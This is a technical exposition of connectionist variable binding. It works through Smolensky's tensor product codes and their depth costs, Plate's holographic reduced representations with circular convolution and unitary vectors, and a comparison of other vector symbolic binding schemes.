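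Since all three operations are linear, a network can combine a long series of them into one matrix. Legendre, Miyata and Smolensky, in *Distributed Recursive Structure Processing*, built a network that turns the parse tree of an English sentence into a tree for its meaning. An active sentence has the form (agent.(verb.patient)), and the output should be (verb.(agent.patient)). In Lisp, this conversion takes five uses of car and cdr and two of cons. The network does it with a single weight matrix, and uses a different matrix for passive sentences. To choose between them, it checks for an auxiliary verb in the position where a passive sentence has one. In their example, "All connectionists are feared by Minsky", the network moves the phrase "all connectionists" to its new position as a unit.

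Legendre and colleagues present this example as an answer to Fodor and Pylyshyn, who doubted that distributed codes could support operations sensitive to structure. It shows that such operations are possible when all the words of a phrase are spread over shared units. However, the researchers calculated the weights from the matrices for car, cdr and cons, so the example doesn't show that a network would learn them.

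### Building every role from "left" and "right"

With no limit on depth, a tree has infinitely many possible positions, and independent vectors for all of them need an infinite-dimensional space. Legendre and colleagues build the position vectors from only two vectors, r₀ for "left" and r₁ for "right", using the rules

r_x0 = r_x ⊗ r₀ and r_x1 = r_x ⊗ r₁

so that r₀₁ = r₀ ⊗ r₁ and r₁₁ = r₁ ⊗ r₁. The tree (a.(b.c)) becomes

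T = a ⊗ r₀ + b ⊗ r₀ ⊗ r₁ + c ⊗ r₁ ⊗ r₁ = a ⊗ r₀ + (b ⊗ r₀ + c ⊗ r₁) ⊗ r₁

The expression in brackets is the code for (b.c). A subtree can therefore be a filler, just as an atom can, and the code for any pair is the left code times r₀ plus the right code times r₁.

The terms have different orders, so they cannot be added entry by entry. Legendre and colleagues give each depth its own block of units and join the blocks into one long vector. We can follow this with the numbers from the earlier example: a = (1, 2), b = (3, −1), c = (2, 1), r₀ = (1, 0) and r₁ = (0.6, 0.8). The blocks are:

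- depth 0: (0, 0), because the tree is not a single atom
- depth 1: a ⊗ r₀ = [[1, 0], [2, 0]]
- depth 2: the matrix M = [[4.2, 1.6], [−0.4, 0.8]], which encodes (b.c), times r₁. This gives two layers, 0.6M and 0.8M

We extract the right part by applying the unbinding vector for r₁, (0, 1.25), to the last index of every block. The depth-2 block gives 1.25 × 0.8M = M, which moves up to depth 1. The depth-1 block gives (0, 0), which moves up to depth 0. The result is exactly the code for (b.c). If we instead apply the unbinding vector for r₀, (1, −0.75), the depth-1 block gives (1, 2), which is a, and the depth-2 block gives 0.6M − 0.75 × 0.8M = 0. Unbinding M with the vectors for r₀ and r₁ returns b and c, respectively.

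The same two unbinding vectors work at every depth. This suits grammar, because a noun phrase follows the same rules in a subordinate clause as in the main clause. Legendre and colleagues developed the code for Harmonic Grammar, a theory that uses weighted constraints to score how well-formed a sentence is. If well-formedness does not depend on depth, each constraint must have the same weight at every level of embedding, so there are far fewer weights to set.

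### Two rates of growth

A leaf at depth D is a filler multiplied by D role vectors, so its tensor has order D + 1 and d_F × d_R^D entries. With separate blocks for all the depths, the total is

d_F × (1 + d_R + d_R² + … + d_R^D)

The network by Legendre and colleagues has d_F = 3, d_R = 2 and a maximum depth of 4, so its tree code takes 3 × 31 = 93 units. They add that exact representation of deeply embedded structure "does not come cheap".

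The size of the code depends heavily on the length of the role vectors. A binary tree needs only d_R = 2, because the role vectors for left and right can be independent in two dimensions. The role space at depth d then has 2^d dimensions, one for each position at that depth. A tree of depth 5 has 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 = 63 positions, so with fillers of 128 numbers the code has 63 × 128 = 8,064 numbers. A code with a separate slot for every position is the same size, so distributed vectors for left and right save no units over local ones, as Legendre and colleagues point out.

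Many discussions of tensor codes instead use role vectors as long as the filler vectors. *Recursive Binding on a Budget* draws both from one space of d dimensions, so binding a filler to k roles gives a tensor of order k + 1 with d^(k+1) entries. The table compares the two conventions for fillers of 128 numbers.

| Depth of the leaves | Role vectors of length 2, all depths stored | Role vectors of length 128, deepest level only |
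|---|---|---|
| 1 | 384 | 16,384 |
| 2 | 896 | 2.1 million |
| 3 | 1,920 | 268 million |
| 4 | 3,968 | 3.4 × 10¹⁰ |
| 5 | 8,064 | 4.4 × 10¹² |

Both columns grow exponentially with depth, but each level multiplies the first by about 2 and the second by 128. *Recursive Binding on a Budget* gives the size of the representation of a parse tree of depth 5 as d⁵, or about 3 × 10¹⁰ numbers for d = 128. By the paper's rule, a filler with five roles has order 6, which would take 128 times as many numbers. An order-5 tensor holds a filler and four roles, so the estimate fits leaves four steps below the root. The length of the role vectors has a larger effect than the extra step, since at four steps the estimate is more than eight million times the figure for roles of length 2.

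Long role vectors make sense when there are many roles or when the roles are themselves made of content. Smolensky finds an example in a model by Rumelhart and McClelland that learns English past tenses. The role of the vowel in "weed" is its place between "w" and "d", which has parts of its own. The code for the vowel in that role is therefore w ⊗ i ⊗ d, where all three vectors describe sounds. A relation between two things can have the same form, with "a is to the left of b" encoded as left-of ⊗ a ⊗ b.

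The size of a code for a relation grows with the number of things related, even without nesting. Halford, Wilson and Phillips, in *Processing Capacity Defined by Relational Complexity*, connect this growth to the limits of human thought. A love triangle relates three people, and a choice of restaurant that depends on money, hunger and the importance of the occasion relates four variables. They argue from experiments that people can process about one four-way relation at a time, and that neural-network models also need more resources for each added variable. For harder problems, people either work in steps or combine several variables into one, which lowers the load but makes some relations inaccessible.

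### The cost of empty positions

A full binary tree of depth D has 2^D leaves, so a code whose size grows as 2^D grows in proportion to the number of leaves. At depth 5, the 32 leaves contain 32 × 128 = 4,096 numbers, and no code could store arbitrary fillers exactly in fewer. The tree code uses 8,064, about twice as many, because it also reserves space for atoms at the shallower positions.

Trees with few leaves for their depth waste far more space. If every left branch ends in an atom, a tree of depth 5 has six leaves, which hold 768 numbers in total, but the code takes 8,064. At depth 20, such a tree has 21 leaves and 2,688 numbers, and the code takes 268 million. Lisp lists have this shape. Smolensky shows that his code for strings is a special case of his code for trees, in which removing the first letter is cdr and adding a letter to the front is cons. A string code can store 21 words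 of 128 numbers each in 2,688 numbers because it reserves only the positions that strings use, while a general tree code also has to reserve all the other branches.

The dimension grows exponentially with D because one fixed set of matrices must be able to put an atom anywhere in any tree up to depth D. Later methods for sparse trees are meant to store only the occupied positions.

### How critics estimated the cost

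Plate objected that vectors whose size grows with each association are hard to use in practical systems, and that tensor codes grow exponentially with the depth of nesting. He was right about the general case, but the best-known numerical estimates rest on assumptions that make the dimension much larger than necessary.

Each level of embedding multiplies the size of a tensor product code by the size of a role vector. With 10 nodes for each filler, enough to distinguish 2¹⁰ = 1,024 items if each node is on or off, and 3 nodes for each role, leaves at depth 5 take 10 × 3⁵ = 2,430 nodes, and storing all depths takes 3,640. Using the same filler and role sizes, Marcus (2001) estimated in *The Algebraic Mind* that a tree with five levels of embedding would need (10 × 3)⁵ = 24,300,000 nodes, which he called "not impossible but not terribly plausible either". His calculation also multiplies by the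 size of a filler at every level. But in the construction he describes, one first forms the tensor for [A B] and then multiplies it by the vector for "right subtree", which adds only a factor of 3. His figure would apply to a code that multiplied in a new filler along with each new role.

Chuma, Otsuka and Sato (2026), in *How to Build Marcus's Algebraic Mind*, still cite the estimate, as about 10⁷ nodes, when they argue that exact unbinding takes too many resources. They propose a fixed-size binding instead.

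The tensor product of two vectors of 20 numbers each has 400 numbers, and the product of three has 8,000. In *Compositionality and Biologically Plausible Models*, Stewart and Eliasmith assumed a vocabulary of 50,000 words, vectors of 3,500 numbers and 100 neurons for each number. They calculated that representing a sentence such as "The cat that the dog chased likes the mouse" with tensor products would then take 1.2 billion neurons, while a fixed-size code would need 350,000.

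The figure of 1.2 billion neurons (3,500² × 100) allows for only one binding per word. "Dog" needs two, one for its role in the relative clause and one for that clause's role in the sentence. Binding three vectors of 3,500 numbers each would take about 4.3 trillion neurons, while Stewart and Eliasmith put the whole brain at about 100 billion.

However, the tensor code does not need vectors of this length. The 3,500 in the published estimate comes from Plate's formula for a fixed-size code that holds up to 100 terms with 99% accuracy. When the same researchers simulated a tensor code, vectors of 20 numbers were enough to recover the agent of a simple relation from 25,000 possible words 95% of the time, with 10% noise. The role vectors can be even shorter, because the example sentence needs only four roles (agent, verb, theme and relative clause), which fit in four dimensions. Even with word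 vectors of 3,500 numbers, storing both levels then takes 3,500 × (4 + 16) × 100 = 7 million neurons. That is 20 times as many as the fixed-size code needs but less than 1% of the published estimate.

Crawford, Gingerich and Eliasmith (2015), in *Biologically Plausible, Human-Scale Knowledge Representation*, list Smolensky's binding among several approaches and report theoretical work suggesting that most of them cannot handle an adult vocabulary without implausible resources. They built a network of about 2.5 million spiking neurons to show that their own representations can. For shallow sentences, whether this objection applies to tensor codes depends on the choice of role vectors. It holds for deep, sparse trees even with the shortest possible roles, because each additional level still doubles the size of the code.

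### Hard and soft limits on depth

One response is to fix a maximum depth. Plate attributes this approach to Smolensky, with four levels as an example, and the network by Legendre and colleagues also has a limit of four. Trees within the limit are represented exactly. Joining two trees moves every leaf one level down, so the network completely loses any leaves already at the maximum depth, while the rest of the tree stays intact.

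People do not seem to fail all at once. Stewart and Eliasmith note that their performance falls gradually as a task gets more complex. Legendre and colleagues proposed softening the limit by allowing the role vectors to be linearly dependent. The network can then represent greater depth with fewer units, with some loss of accuracy. They did not have space to report their preliminary results, and Plate remarked that it was unclear how the scheme behaves near or beyond its limit.

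Suppose we replace the 63 independent position vectors of the depth-5 code with random unit vectors in 63 dimensions, one for each position at any depth. With 128-dimensional fillers, the code still has 8,064 numbers, whereas an exact code for trees of depth 20 would need 268 million. If the tree of depth 20 with 21 leaves has fillers of length 1, and we use each position vector as its own cue, the earlier estimate of crosstalk gives an error in a recovered filler with a typical length of √(20/63), or about 0.56. A network could often still identify the right word from a list. But T₀ and T₁ require independent position vectors, so no matrix can perform car or cdr exactly on all the trees that this code allows.

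Marcus reports that Smolensky, Legendre and Miyata suggested in 1992 that this gradual loss might correspond to the difficulty people have with complex structures, but he knew of no evidence that the two match. He proposed instead using many ready-made small trees of registers, called treelets, whose total size grows in proportion to the complexity of what they store. He leaves open whether treelets have a fixed size, but one version limits each treelet to four levels and splits longer sentences among several. He cites a 1971 experiment by Bransford and Franks in which a new sentence that combined the content of several others sometimes seemed more familiar to people than the sentences they had heard. This would make sense if people store a complex sentence in small pieces.

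Other researchers used products but discarded most of them. Smolensky reports that Rumelhart and McClelland discarded many of the units in their past-tense model to reduce its size. Touretzky and Hinton went further in a system that stored triples of letters. Three pools of N units have N³ possible products, and their representation in effect keeps only the N on the diagonal, so it is no larger than the code for a single letter. Circular convolution, the binding operation Plate proposed, also returns a vector of the original size, but it sums the products in groups instead of discarding them.

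## Circular convolution: a binding that keeps its size

A binding is closed if the code for a pair has the same dimension as each of the two vectors bound. Smolensky's binding is not closed. With a closed binding, two vectors of n numbers give another vector of n numbers, which can then be the filler of a further pair without the code growing. *Vector Symbolic Architectures answer Jackendoff's challenges for cognitive neuroscience* describes the general method as computing the n² products of the outer product and then applying a function that reduces them to n numbers.

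Plate proposed the best-known closed binding in 1991 and called the codes built with it holographic reduced representations. The name comes from Hinton's reduced descriptions, which the codes implement, and from holographic storage, which uses closely related mathematics.

### Summing the wrapped diagonals

Let c be a role vector and x a filler vector, with three numbers each. Their outer product has nine entries. The table shows each entry and the sum it goes into.

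| | x₀ | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| **c₀** | c₀x₀ → t₀ | c₀x₁ → t₁ | c₀x₂ → t₂ |
| **c₁** | c₁x₀ → t₁ | c₁x₁ → t₂ | c₁x₂ → t₀ |
| **c₂** | c₂x₀ → t₂ | c₂x₁ → t₀ | c₂x₂ → t₁ |

The entry in row p and column q goes into the sum numbered p + q, and if p + q is 3 or more we subtract 3. Entries on the same diagonal therefore share a sum, and a diagonal that runs off one edge of the table continues at the opposite edge. The three sums are the circular convolution of c and x, written c ⊛ x:

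- t₀ = c₀x₀ + c₂x₁ + c₁x₂
- t₁ = c₁x₀ + c₀x₁ + c₂x₂
- t₂ = c₂x₀ + c₁x₁ + c₀x₂

Every product goes into exactly one sum, and the assignment is the same for all vectors. Circular convolution is therefore a fixed linear compression of the tensor product. With n = 512, it reduces 262,144 numbers to 512. The sum of several bound pairs is the same compression applied to Smolensky's matrix T, which is why *Recursive Binding on a Budget* treats fixed-size codes as approximations of tensor codes. Frady, Kleyko and Sommer (2020) describe other closed bindings similarly in *Variable Binding for Sparse Distributed Representations*. Some keep only the main diagonal of the outer product.

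Because circular convolution is linear, binding a role to a sum of fillers gives the sum of the separate bindings, and similar fillers bound to the same role have similar codes. It is also commutative and associative, so the order and grouping of the vectors in a chain of bindings make no difference.

Older memory models used ordinary convolution, which sums the same diagonals without wrapping them. For n = 3, this gives five sums, and in general 2n − 1. Binding the result to another vector of n numbers gives 3n − 2. With n = 512, the code grows from 512 numbers to 1,023 and then 1,534. It grows far more slowly than a tensor, but a bound pair still doesn't fit into the units that held its parts. According to Plate, Janet Metcalfe Eich had dealt with this by discarding the elements outside the central n, and Bennet Murdock by using vectors of infinite length. For n = 3, circular convolution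 instead adds the fourth of the five sums to the first and the fifth to the second, so every product still contributes.

Even after nine numbers are compressed into three, we can usually recover the filler if we know c. The three equations for t are linear in the unknowns x₀, x₁ and x₂, and they have a single solution for most choices of c. For these choices, information is lost only when a sum contains several pairs.

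### Why correlation recovers the filler

To recover x, Plate uses circular correlation, which sums the outer product of c and t along the diagonals that run the other way:

- y₀ = c₀t₀ + c₁t₁ + c₂t₂
- y₁ = c₀t₁ + c₁t₂ + c₂t₀
- y₂ = c₀t₂ + c₁t₀ + c₂t₁

Substituting the formulas for t and collecting terms gives

y₀ = (c₀² + c₁² + c₂²) x₀ + s (x₁ + x₂), where s = c₀c₁ + c₁c₂ + c₀c₂

and y₁ and y₂ have the same form. The wanted element is multiplied by a sum of squares, which is the squared length of c. The unwanted elements are multiplied by s, a sum of products of different elements of c. So y is close to x if c has a length near 1 and s is near 0.

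Random vectors satisfy both conditions approximately. If the elements of c are independent with mean 0, each product in s has mean 0, and so does s. If the elements also have variance 1/n, their n squares add up to 1 on average. For larger n, the algebra is the same except that each unwanted element of x has its own coefficient, a sum of n products.

A nonzero mean can add a large error to y. Suppose all the elements are positive, like firing rates, and half of each vector's squared length comes from its mean. Each unwanted coefficient then averages 1/2 instead of 0, so every element of y contains about half the sum of all the other elements of x. With n = 512, that adds about 8 to every element, while the elements of x are only about 0.04.

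The variance only sets the scale. Velasquez Olivera, Thomas and Saad (2026) show in *Disentanglement with Holographic Reduced Representations* that changing it multiplies signal and noise by the same factor. They also trained a network to compress images into sums of role-filler pairs, with a penalty that pushed its vectors towards mean 0 and variance 1/n. During training, the means stayed near 0 but the variances drifted. Such drift would do more harm in nested structures, because each binding multiplies the expected squared length by n times the variance. With a variance of 2/n, a filler ten levels deep would have 1,024 times the expected squared length of an unbound one.

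Retrieval is very noisy even when only one pair is stored. The noise in one element of y is a sum of n − 1 products, each multiplying an unwanted coefficient by an element of x. Both factors have a variance of about 1/n, so the sum also has a variance of about 1/n, as large as that of an element of x. The cosine between y and x is therefore about 1/√2, or 0.71. This is enough to recognise x from a list, since two unrelated vectors of 512 numbers have a typical cosine of 0.04. Each additional pair in the sum adds about the same amount of noise, which Velasquez Olivera and colleagues express as a signal-to-noise ratio of 1/k for k pairs.

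### Binding as multiplication of frequencies

The discrete Fourier transform rewrites a vector of n numbers as n complex numbers, called Fourier coefficients, one for each frequency. Each coefficient has a magnitude and a phase, which is an angle. An inverse transform recovers the original vector exactly.

In Fourier form, circular convolution becomes elementwise multiplication. Coefficient j of c ⊛ x is coefficient j of c times coefficient j of x, so binding multiplies the magnitudes and adds the phases. Computing the n sums directly takes n² multiplications, while the fast Fourier transform takes a number of steps proportional to n log n. For n = 512, n² is 262,144 and n log₂ n is 4,608, although each step of the transform does more work than one multiplication. Plate estimated that the transform becomes faster at about n = 32. A system that keeps all its vectors in Fourier form can skip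 the transforms and bind in time proportional to n, but its clean-up memory then has to handle complex numbers.

### Approximate and exact inverses

Correlating with c is the same as convolving with a rearranged copy of c that keeps the first element and reverses the rest. For four elements, (c₀, c₁, c₂, c₃) becomes (c₀, c₃, c₂, c₁). This rearranged copy is the involution of c, written c\*, which Plate also calls the approximate inverse. Replacing correlation with convolution simplifies the algebra, because correlation does not follow the ordinary rules of multiplication.

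The Fourier form shows why decoding with c\* is approximate. If a Fourier coefficient of c has magnitude ρ, the matching coefficient of c\* has the same magnitude and the opposite phase. Binding x with c and then with c\* therefore cancels the phase and multiplies that coefficient of x by ρ². *Towards High Semantic Fidelity* (2026) points out that the noise in a decoded vector depends entirely on how far the values of ρ² are from 1. For random vectors, these values average 1 but vary widely, and about one in a hundred is below 0.01.

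The exact inverse has magnitude 1/ρ instead of ρ, so it undoes the binding of a single pair completely. But it also multiplies any error in the code by 1/ρ, and when a sum contains several pairs, the other pairs act as errors. At a coefficient where ρ is 0.1, the exact inverse magnifies these errors tenfold, while the approximate inverse shrinks them tenfold, along with the small part of the signal that the coefficient carries.

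For example, when n = 2, the Fourier coefficients of c are c₀ + c₁ and c₀ − c₁. For c = (0.8, 0.7) they are 1.5 and 0.1, and the exact inverse of c is (5.33, −4.67). An error of 0.1 in the first element of the code then changes the decoded vector by (0.53, −0.47). Long vectors almost always have a few weak coefficients like the 0.1 here. If the elements are normally distributed, the average of 1/ρ² is infinite, and so is the expected noise power after exact decoding. Plate therefore decodes with the approximate inverse, although it returns a noisy filler even when the code contains only one pair.

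### Unitary vectors

The two inverses are identical if every Fourier coefficient of c has magnitude 1. Plate calls such vectors unitary. Unbinding a single pair with a unitary role is exact, and it doesn't amplify errors because the inverse only changes phases.

*Learning Holographic Reduced Representations with Clifford Variational Autoencoders* (Abid and Furlong, 2026) describes the usual way to make a unitary vector, which is to set all its Fourier magnitudes to 1, choose the phases at random, and apply the inverse Fourier transform. The phases must come in opposite pairs for the resulting vector to be real. Abid and Furlong also trained a network to compress images into unitary vectors by having it output only phases.

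Unitary roles remove the noise that a pair causes for itself but not the crosstalk from other pairs. With k pairs in the sum, the noise power falls from about k times that of the signal to about k − 1 times. With one pair, this makes a noisy filler perfect, but with 20 pairs it hardly matters. In *Learning with Holographic Reduced Representations*, Ganesan, Gao and colleagues (2021) make a vector unitary by dividing each Fourier coefficient by its magnitude. They found it difficult to use more than 10 bindings in a sum with ordinary vectors, and they say this change let them query up to a hundred times as many. Removing a pair's own noise cannot explain an improvement of this size. A likelier reason is that their formula for testing whether a pair is present uses the exact inverse, which works badly for ordinary vectors.

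Unitary roles help most with deep nesting. To reach a filler D levels down, we have to undo D bindings, and each one multiplies every Fourier coefficient by its own random ρ². On average this leaves the part of the result that points along x unchanged, but it doubles the squared length of the whole. The cosine between the decoded vector and x is therefore about 1/√(2^D), even if the code contains nothing else:

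| Levels of nesting | Cosine with ordinary random roles | Cosine with unitary roles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.18 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.03 | 1 |

The calculation assumes a different role vector at each level. Using the same one twice is worse, and gives 0.41 at two levels. With ordinary vectors, the size of the code stays fixed but the noise grows exponentially with depth. Plate describes the extra loss in deep structures as slight, which is fair for the two levels in his examples but not for ten. *Hyper-Dimensional Fingerprints as Molecular Representations* (2026), which encodes molecules by repeatedly binding the vectors of neighbouring atoms, uses unitary vectors to avoid this loss, because repeated binding would otherwise concentrate the information in a few Fourier coefficients.

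The same problem affects memories that a program changes many times. Plate represents a stack as x₁ + p ⊛ x₂ + p ⊛ p ⊛ x₃ and so on, with the top item first. To add an item, we bind the whole stack to p and add the new item's vector. To remove one, we subtract its vector and bind the rest to p\*. Adding an item and then removing it leaves the stack bound to p ⊛ p\*. With an ordinary p, this distorts the stack slightly, and each further round distorts it more. With a unitary p, the stack comes back unchanged.

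Plate left open whether these advantages justify another constraint on the vectors. The sum of unitary vectors is generally not unitary, so keeping every vector unitary would require replacing addition with a nonlinear operation. A less demanding option is to require only the roles to be unitary. A clause can then still be a filler and be recovered exactly from its binding with a role, even though its code is a sum, because only the vector used for unbinding has to be unitary.

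### Six sentences in 512 numbers

Plate tested the method on six sentences, using vectors of 512 numbers with ordinary, non-unitary roles. He started from random vectors for features such as "person", "food" and "agent", and built the other vectors from them. Mark, John, Paul and Luke are sums of three parts, as in the earlier example of Mark, divided by √3 to keep the expected length at 1. The role "agent of eating" combines a general agent vector with a random part. "Mark ate the fish" is then

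s₁ = (eat + agent-of-eating ⊛ Mark + object-of-eating ⊛ the-fish) / √3

where "eat" is a label for the type of event. "Hunger caused Mark to eat the fish" has the same form, and s₁ is the filler of its object role:

s₂ = (cause + agent-of-causing ⊛ hunger + object-of-causing ⊛ s₁) / √3

Both codes have 512 numbers. The other four sentences were "John ate", "John saw Mark", "John saw the fish" and "The fish saw John".

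Inner products between sentence vectors reflect some of the sentences' structure without any unbinding. The inner product of "John saw the fish" and "John saw Mark" is 0.71, while that of "John saw the fish" and "The fish saw John" is only 0.33, although they contain the same words. This is the systematic relation between whole and parts that Hinton wanted. It does not extend to nested clauses. The inner product of s₁ and s₂ is 0.02, because binding s₁ to a role produces a vector that looks unrelated to s₁.

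In *Estimating analogical similarity by dot-products of Holographic Reduced Representations*, Plate tested such comparisons on short stories, using vectors of 2,048 numbers. The reference story was "Spot bit Jane, causing Jane to flee from Spot". A story with the same structure, in which a cat bites a mouse and the mouse flees, scored 0.39 on average. A story with a different structure, in which the mouse bites the cat and then flees, also scored 0.39. The dot product did not reflect that one individual fills two roles. Plate corrected this by mixing each filler with a vector for its other role, so that Spot in the fleeing clause was partly "something that bites". The story with the same structure then scored 0.61 and the other still 0.39, and the scores ranked all five stories he compared correctly in each of 100 runs.

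To find out who ate the fish, we bind s₁ to the approximate inverse of agent-of-eating and compare the result with every vector in a list of known items. In the table, each row gives the three best matches from the sentence simulation:

| Question | Best match | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent of "Mark ate the fish" | Mark 0.62 | John 0.47 | Paul 0.41 |
| Object of "Mark ate the fish" | the fish 0.69 | "fish" feature 0.44 | "food" feature 0.39 |
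| Object of "Hunger caused Mark to eat the fish" | s₁ 0.63 | "John ate" 0.46 | "eat" label 0.43 |
| Agent of the clause inside that sentence | Mark 0.27 | Paul 0.23 | Luke 0.22 |
| Object of "John ate" | "food" feature 0.07 | the bread 0.06 | object-of-seeing 0.06 |

All the answers that exist are correct. For the last question there is nothing to find, and the low scores show it.

The scores in the first row are close to what the construction predicts. The agent pair is one of three terms divided by √3, so Mark should score about 0.58. The other people share two of Mark's three parts, so they should score about 0.38. Plate calculated that a random choice of vectors would identify Mark correctly with a probability of at least 0.996 if there were three other people in the list, and 0.984 if there were 100. The probability is over the choice of vectors, and once they are fixed, a given question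 always gets the same answer.

### What the clean-up restores

There are two ways to answer the question about the nested clause. The fast way is to bind s₂ to the approximate inverses of both roles and look up only the final result. The fourth row of the table shows the result, with Mark ahead of Paul by 0.04. Two unrelated vectors of 512 numbers can have a similarity of about that size by chance, so a different set of random vectors could easily have put Paul first. Dividing by √3 at each of the two levels reduces Mark's expected score to 0.33 and his expected lead over other people to 0.11, and both levels add noise.

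The slower way cleans up between the two extractions. We extract the object of s₂ and compare it with the list. The best match is s₁ at 0.63, ahead of "John ate" at 0.46. We then discard the noisy vector and use the stored copy of s₁. Extracting the agent from that copy is the same calculation as in the first row, and Mark scores 0.62 against 0.47 for John. The first lookup removed all the noise from the outer level and restored the clause to its full length. Errors therefore do not build up from one level to the next, as long as each lookup picks the right item.

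Plate presents the two methods as a trade-off between speed and accuracy. The faster method still gives partial information, since its three best matches are all people. Clean-up takes longer because it compares the noisy vector with every item in the list, at least in the simple form Plate used for his simulations.

The detail that a clean-up restores comes from the list of stored items. The code for the sentence contains only enough information to identify which item is meant. Plate estimates that identifying three pairs drawn from 1,024 items takes slightly less than 60 bits, which is little for a vector of 512 numbers. Reconstructing six arbitrary vectors of 512 numbers would take far more information than the code can hold.

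An intermediate clean-up therefore works only if the whole clause is already in the list. In the simulation it was, because Plate had stored all six sentences. When he splits long sequences into shorter chunks, he also adds a new item to the memory for every chunk. A system has to store each new clause's code before it can clean up to it later, so the fixed-size vector depends on a second memory that grows with the number of clauses.

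## How the fixed-size bindings differ on hard cases

Circular convolution compresses the outer product into a vector of the original size, and at least half a dozen other methods are in use. They all behave much alike when storing a few labelled facts, such as a country's capital and currency. The choice matters more when order carries meaning, when a role occurs twice, when a system compares codes without unbinding them, or when a network has to learn its vectors.

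### Adding angles and multiplying matrices

The simplest closed binding multiplies matching elements. In Ross Gayler's multiply-add-permute scheme, every element of the role c and the filler x is +1 or −1, and the code is

tᵢ = cᵢxᵢ

Since cᵢ² = 1, multiplying by c again returns x exactly, so this binding is called self-inverse. For example, c = (1, −1, 1, −1) and x = (1, 1, −1, −1) give (1, −1, −1, 1), and multiplying by c again restores x.

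Pentti Kanerva's binary spatter codes use 0s and 1s and bind with exclusive or (XOR), which gives 1 where two bits differ. If we write 0 as +1 and 1 as −1, XOR becomes Gayler's multiplication. Binary spatter codes superpose vectors by giving each bit the value that most of the stored vectors have, so the result is still binary (Patyk-Łońska, Czachor and Aerts, *A comparison of geometric analogues of Holographic Reduced Representations*). Gayler's scheme can threshold its sums in a similar way or keep them in full.

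Fourier holographic representations store a vector as n angles. Element j of the role is the complex number e^(iθⱼ), element j of the filler is e^(iφⱼ), and

tⱼ = e^(i(θⱼ + φⱼ))

Unbinding subtracts the role's angles. This is circular convolution with unitary vectors, without the Fourier transforms.

Sparse block codes split the vector into blocks of L elements, each containing a single 1 whose position represents one of L equally spaced angles. Binding adds the positions of the 1s modulo L, and unbinding subtracts them. With L = 4, binding a role with 1s at positions (1, 3) to a filler with 1s at (2, 2) gives (3, 1). Schlegel, Neubert and Protzel (2020), in *A Comparison of Vector Symbolic Architectures*, point out that this is the Fourier binding with angles rounded to L levels, and that two levels give the binary codes.

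*Representing Objects, Relations, and Sequences* (2015), by Stephen Gallant and Wendy Okaywe, gives each role a fixed n × n matrix M and binds a vector x to it by t = Mx. If M is an arbitrary random matrix, some roles may produce much larger codes than others and mask the smaller ones, and the imbalance grows when matrices multiply in nested structures. *Orthogonal Matrices for MBAT Vector Symbolic Architectures* (2022) avoids this by using random orthogonal matrices, which preserve vector length and allow exact unbinding with the transpose Mᵀ.

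Jan Gosmann and Chris Eliasmith's vector-derived binding, which *A Survey on Hyperdimensional Computing aka Vector Symbolic Architectures, Part I* (2021) lists as an alternative to convolution, builds the matrix from the role vector. With n = 1,024, the role's elements fill a 32 × 32 matrix C, scaled by n^(1/4), and the filler splits into 32 segments of 32 numbers. The code is

t = (Cx₁, Cx₂, …, Cx₃₂)

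and unbinding multiplies each segment by Cᵀ. The columns of C have expected squared length 1 but a typical cosine of about 0.18 with one another, so CᵀC is only roughly the identity and the inverse is approximate.

Yeung, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Holographic Reduced Representations*, replace each phase with an m × m unitary matrix, the complex counterpart of an orthogonal one. A vector is a list of D such blocks, and binding multiplies them pairwise:

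Tⱼ = AⱼBⱼ

Multiplying on the left by the conjugate transpose of Aⱼ returns Bⱼ exactly. Blocks of size 1 give the Fourier binding, which keeps only the diagonal of the outer product of the phases. Larger blocks keep square pieces along the diagonal, and a single block of maximal size keeps the whole product. Storage grows with the block size m, so a vector with 1,000 phases takes 1,000 complex numbers with m = 1, 10,000 with m = 10, and a million with m = 1,000.

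In the table, n is the number of stored elements.

| Binding | Inverse for a single pair | Commutative | Steps per binding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circular convolution | approximate, or exact with unitary roles | yes | n log n |
| Elementwise product of ±1 vectors | exact | yes | n |
| XOR | exact | yes | n |
| Elementwise product of phases | exact | yes | n |
| Sparse block codes | exact | yes | n/L |
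| Orthogonal matrix | exact | no | n² |
| Vector-derived matrix | approximate | no | n^1.5 |
| Unitary blocks | exact | no, if m > 1 | nm |

Schlegel and colleagues list n² steps for the vector-derived binding too, but most entries of its full matrix are zero, and skipping them reduces the count to n^1.5. Where unbinding is called "exact", that applies only to one pair on its own, because the other pairs in a sum still add crosstalk.

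### Order

A commutative binding gives "the cup is to the left of the plate" and "the plate is to the left of the cup" the same code if we write the relation as left-of ⊛ cup ⊛ plate. We can avoid this by binding each object to its own role and adding the pairs, but the problem returns with nesting. In the tree ((a.b).(c.d)), b is the right part of the left part, so its roles combine to r₁ ⊛ r₀. The roles of c, the left part of the right part, combine to r₀ ⊛ r₁. These are equal if the binding is commutative, so the tree has the same code as ((a.c).(b.d)). The outer product distinguishes the two positions because r₁ ⊗ r₀ and r₀ ⊗ r₁ are different matrices.

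The usual repair is a permutation, a fixed reordering ρ of a vector's elements. Du, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Layer Design of Vector-Symbolic Computing*, encode the word "good" as

g ⊙ ρ(o) ⊙ ρ²(o) ⊙ ρ³(d)

where ⊙ is an elementwise binding and ρ² means applying ρ twice. Without ρ, every anagram of "good" would have the same code. For trees, we can permute each code before binding it to the next role. The combined role of b is then r₀ ⊙ ρ(r₁) and that of c is r₁ ⊙ ρ(r₀), and these are unrelated vectors.

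Many systems permute with a cyclic shift, which moves every element along by one place. This encodes order when the binding is an elementwise product but not when it is circular convolution, because shifting either input of a convolution only shifts the output. The word "the" would be coded as t ⊛ ρ(h) ⊛ ρ²(e) = ρ³(t ⊛ h ⊛ e), which is also the code for "eth". Convolution needs a permutation that is not a shift, such as a random one.

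Matrix bindings keep order without a permutation, since M₁M₂ and M₂M₁ generally differ. Chung, Lillemark and colleagues chose unitary blocks for a custom chip for this reason in *Vector-Space Projection and Unified Complex-Valued Acceleration* (2026). A permutation does no arithmetic but moves every element through memory, which is slow and takes up wiring. However, in a test with five-item sequences and ten classes, comparing vectors stored as lists of matrices took 12 to 38 times as long as comparing Fourier vectors. Storing each matrix as a plain list of numbers brought the time within 5% of the Fourier code without changing the similarity scores, which depend only on products of matching entries. This speeds up comparison, but binding still takes matrix multiplications.

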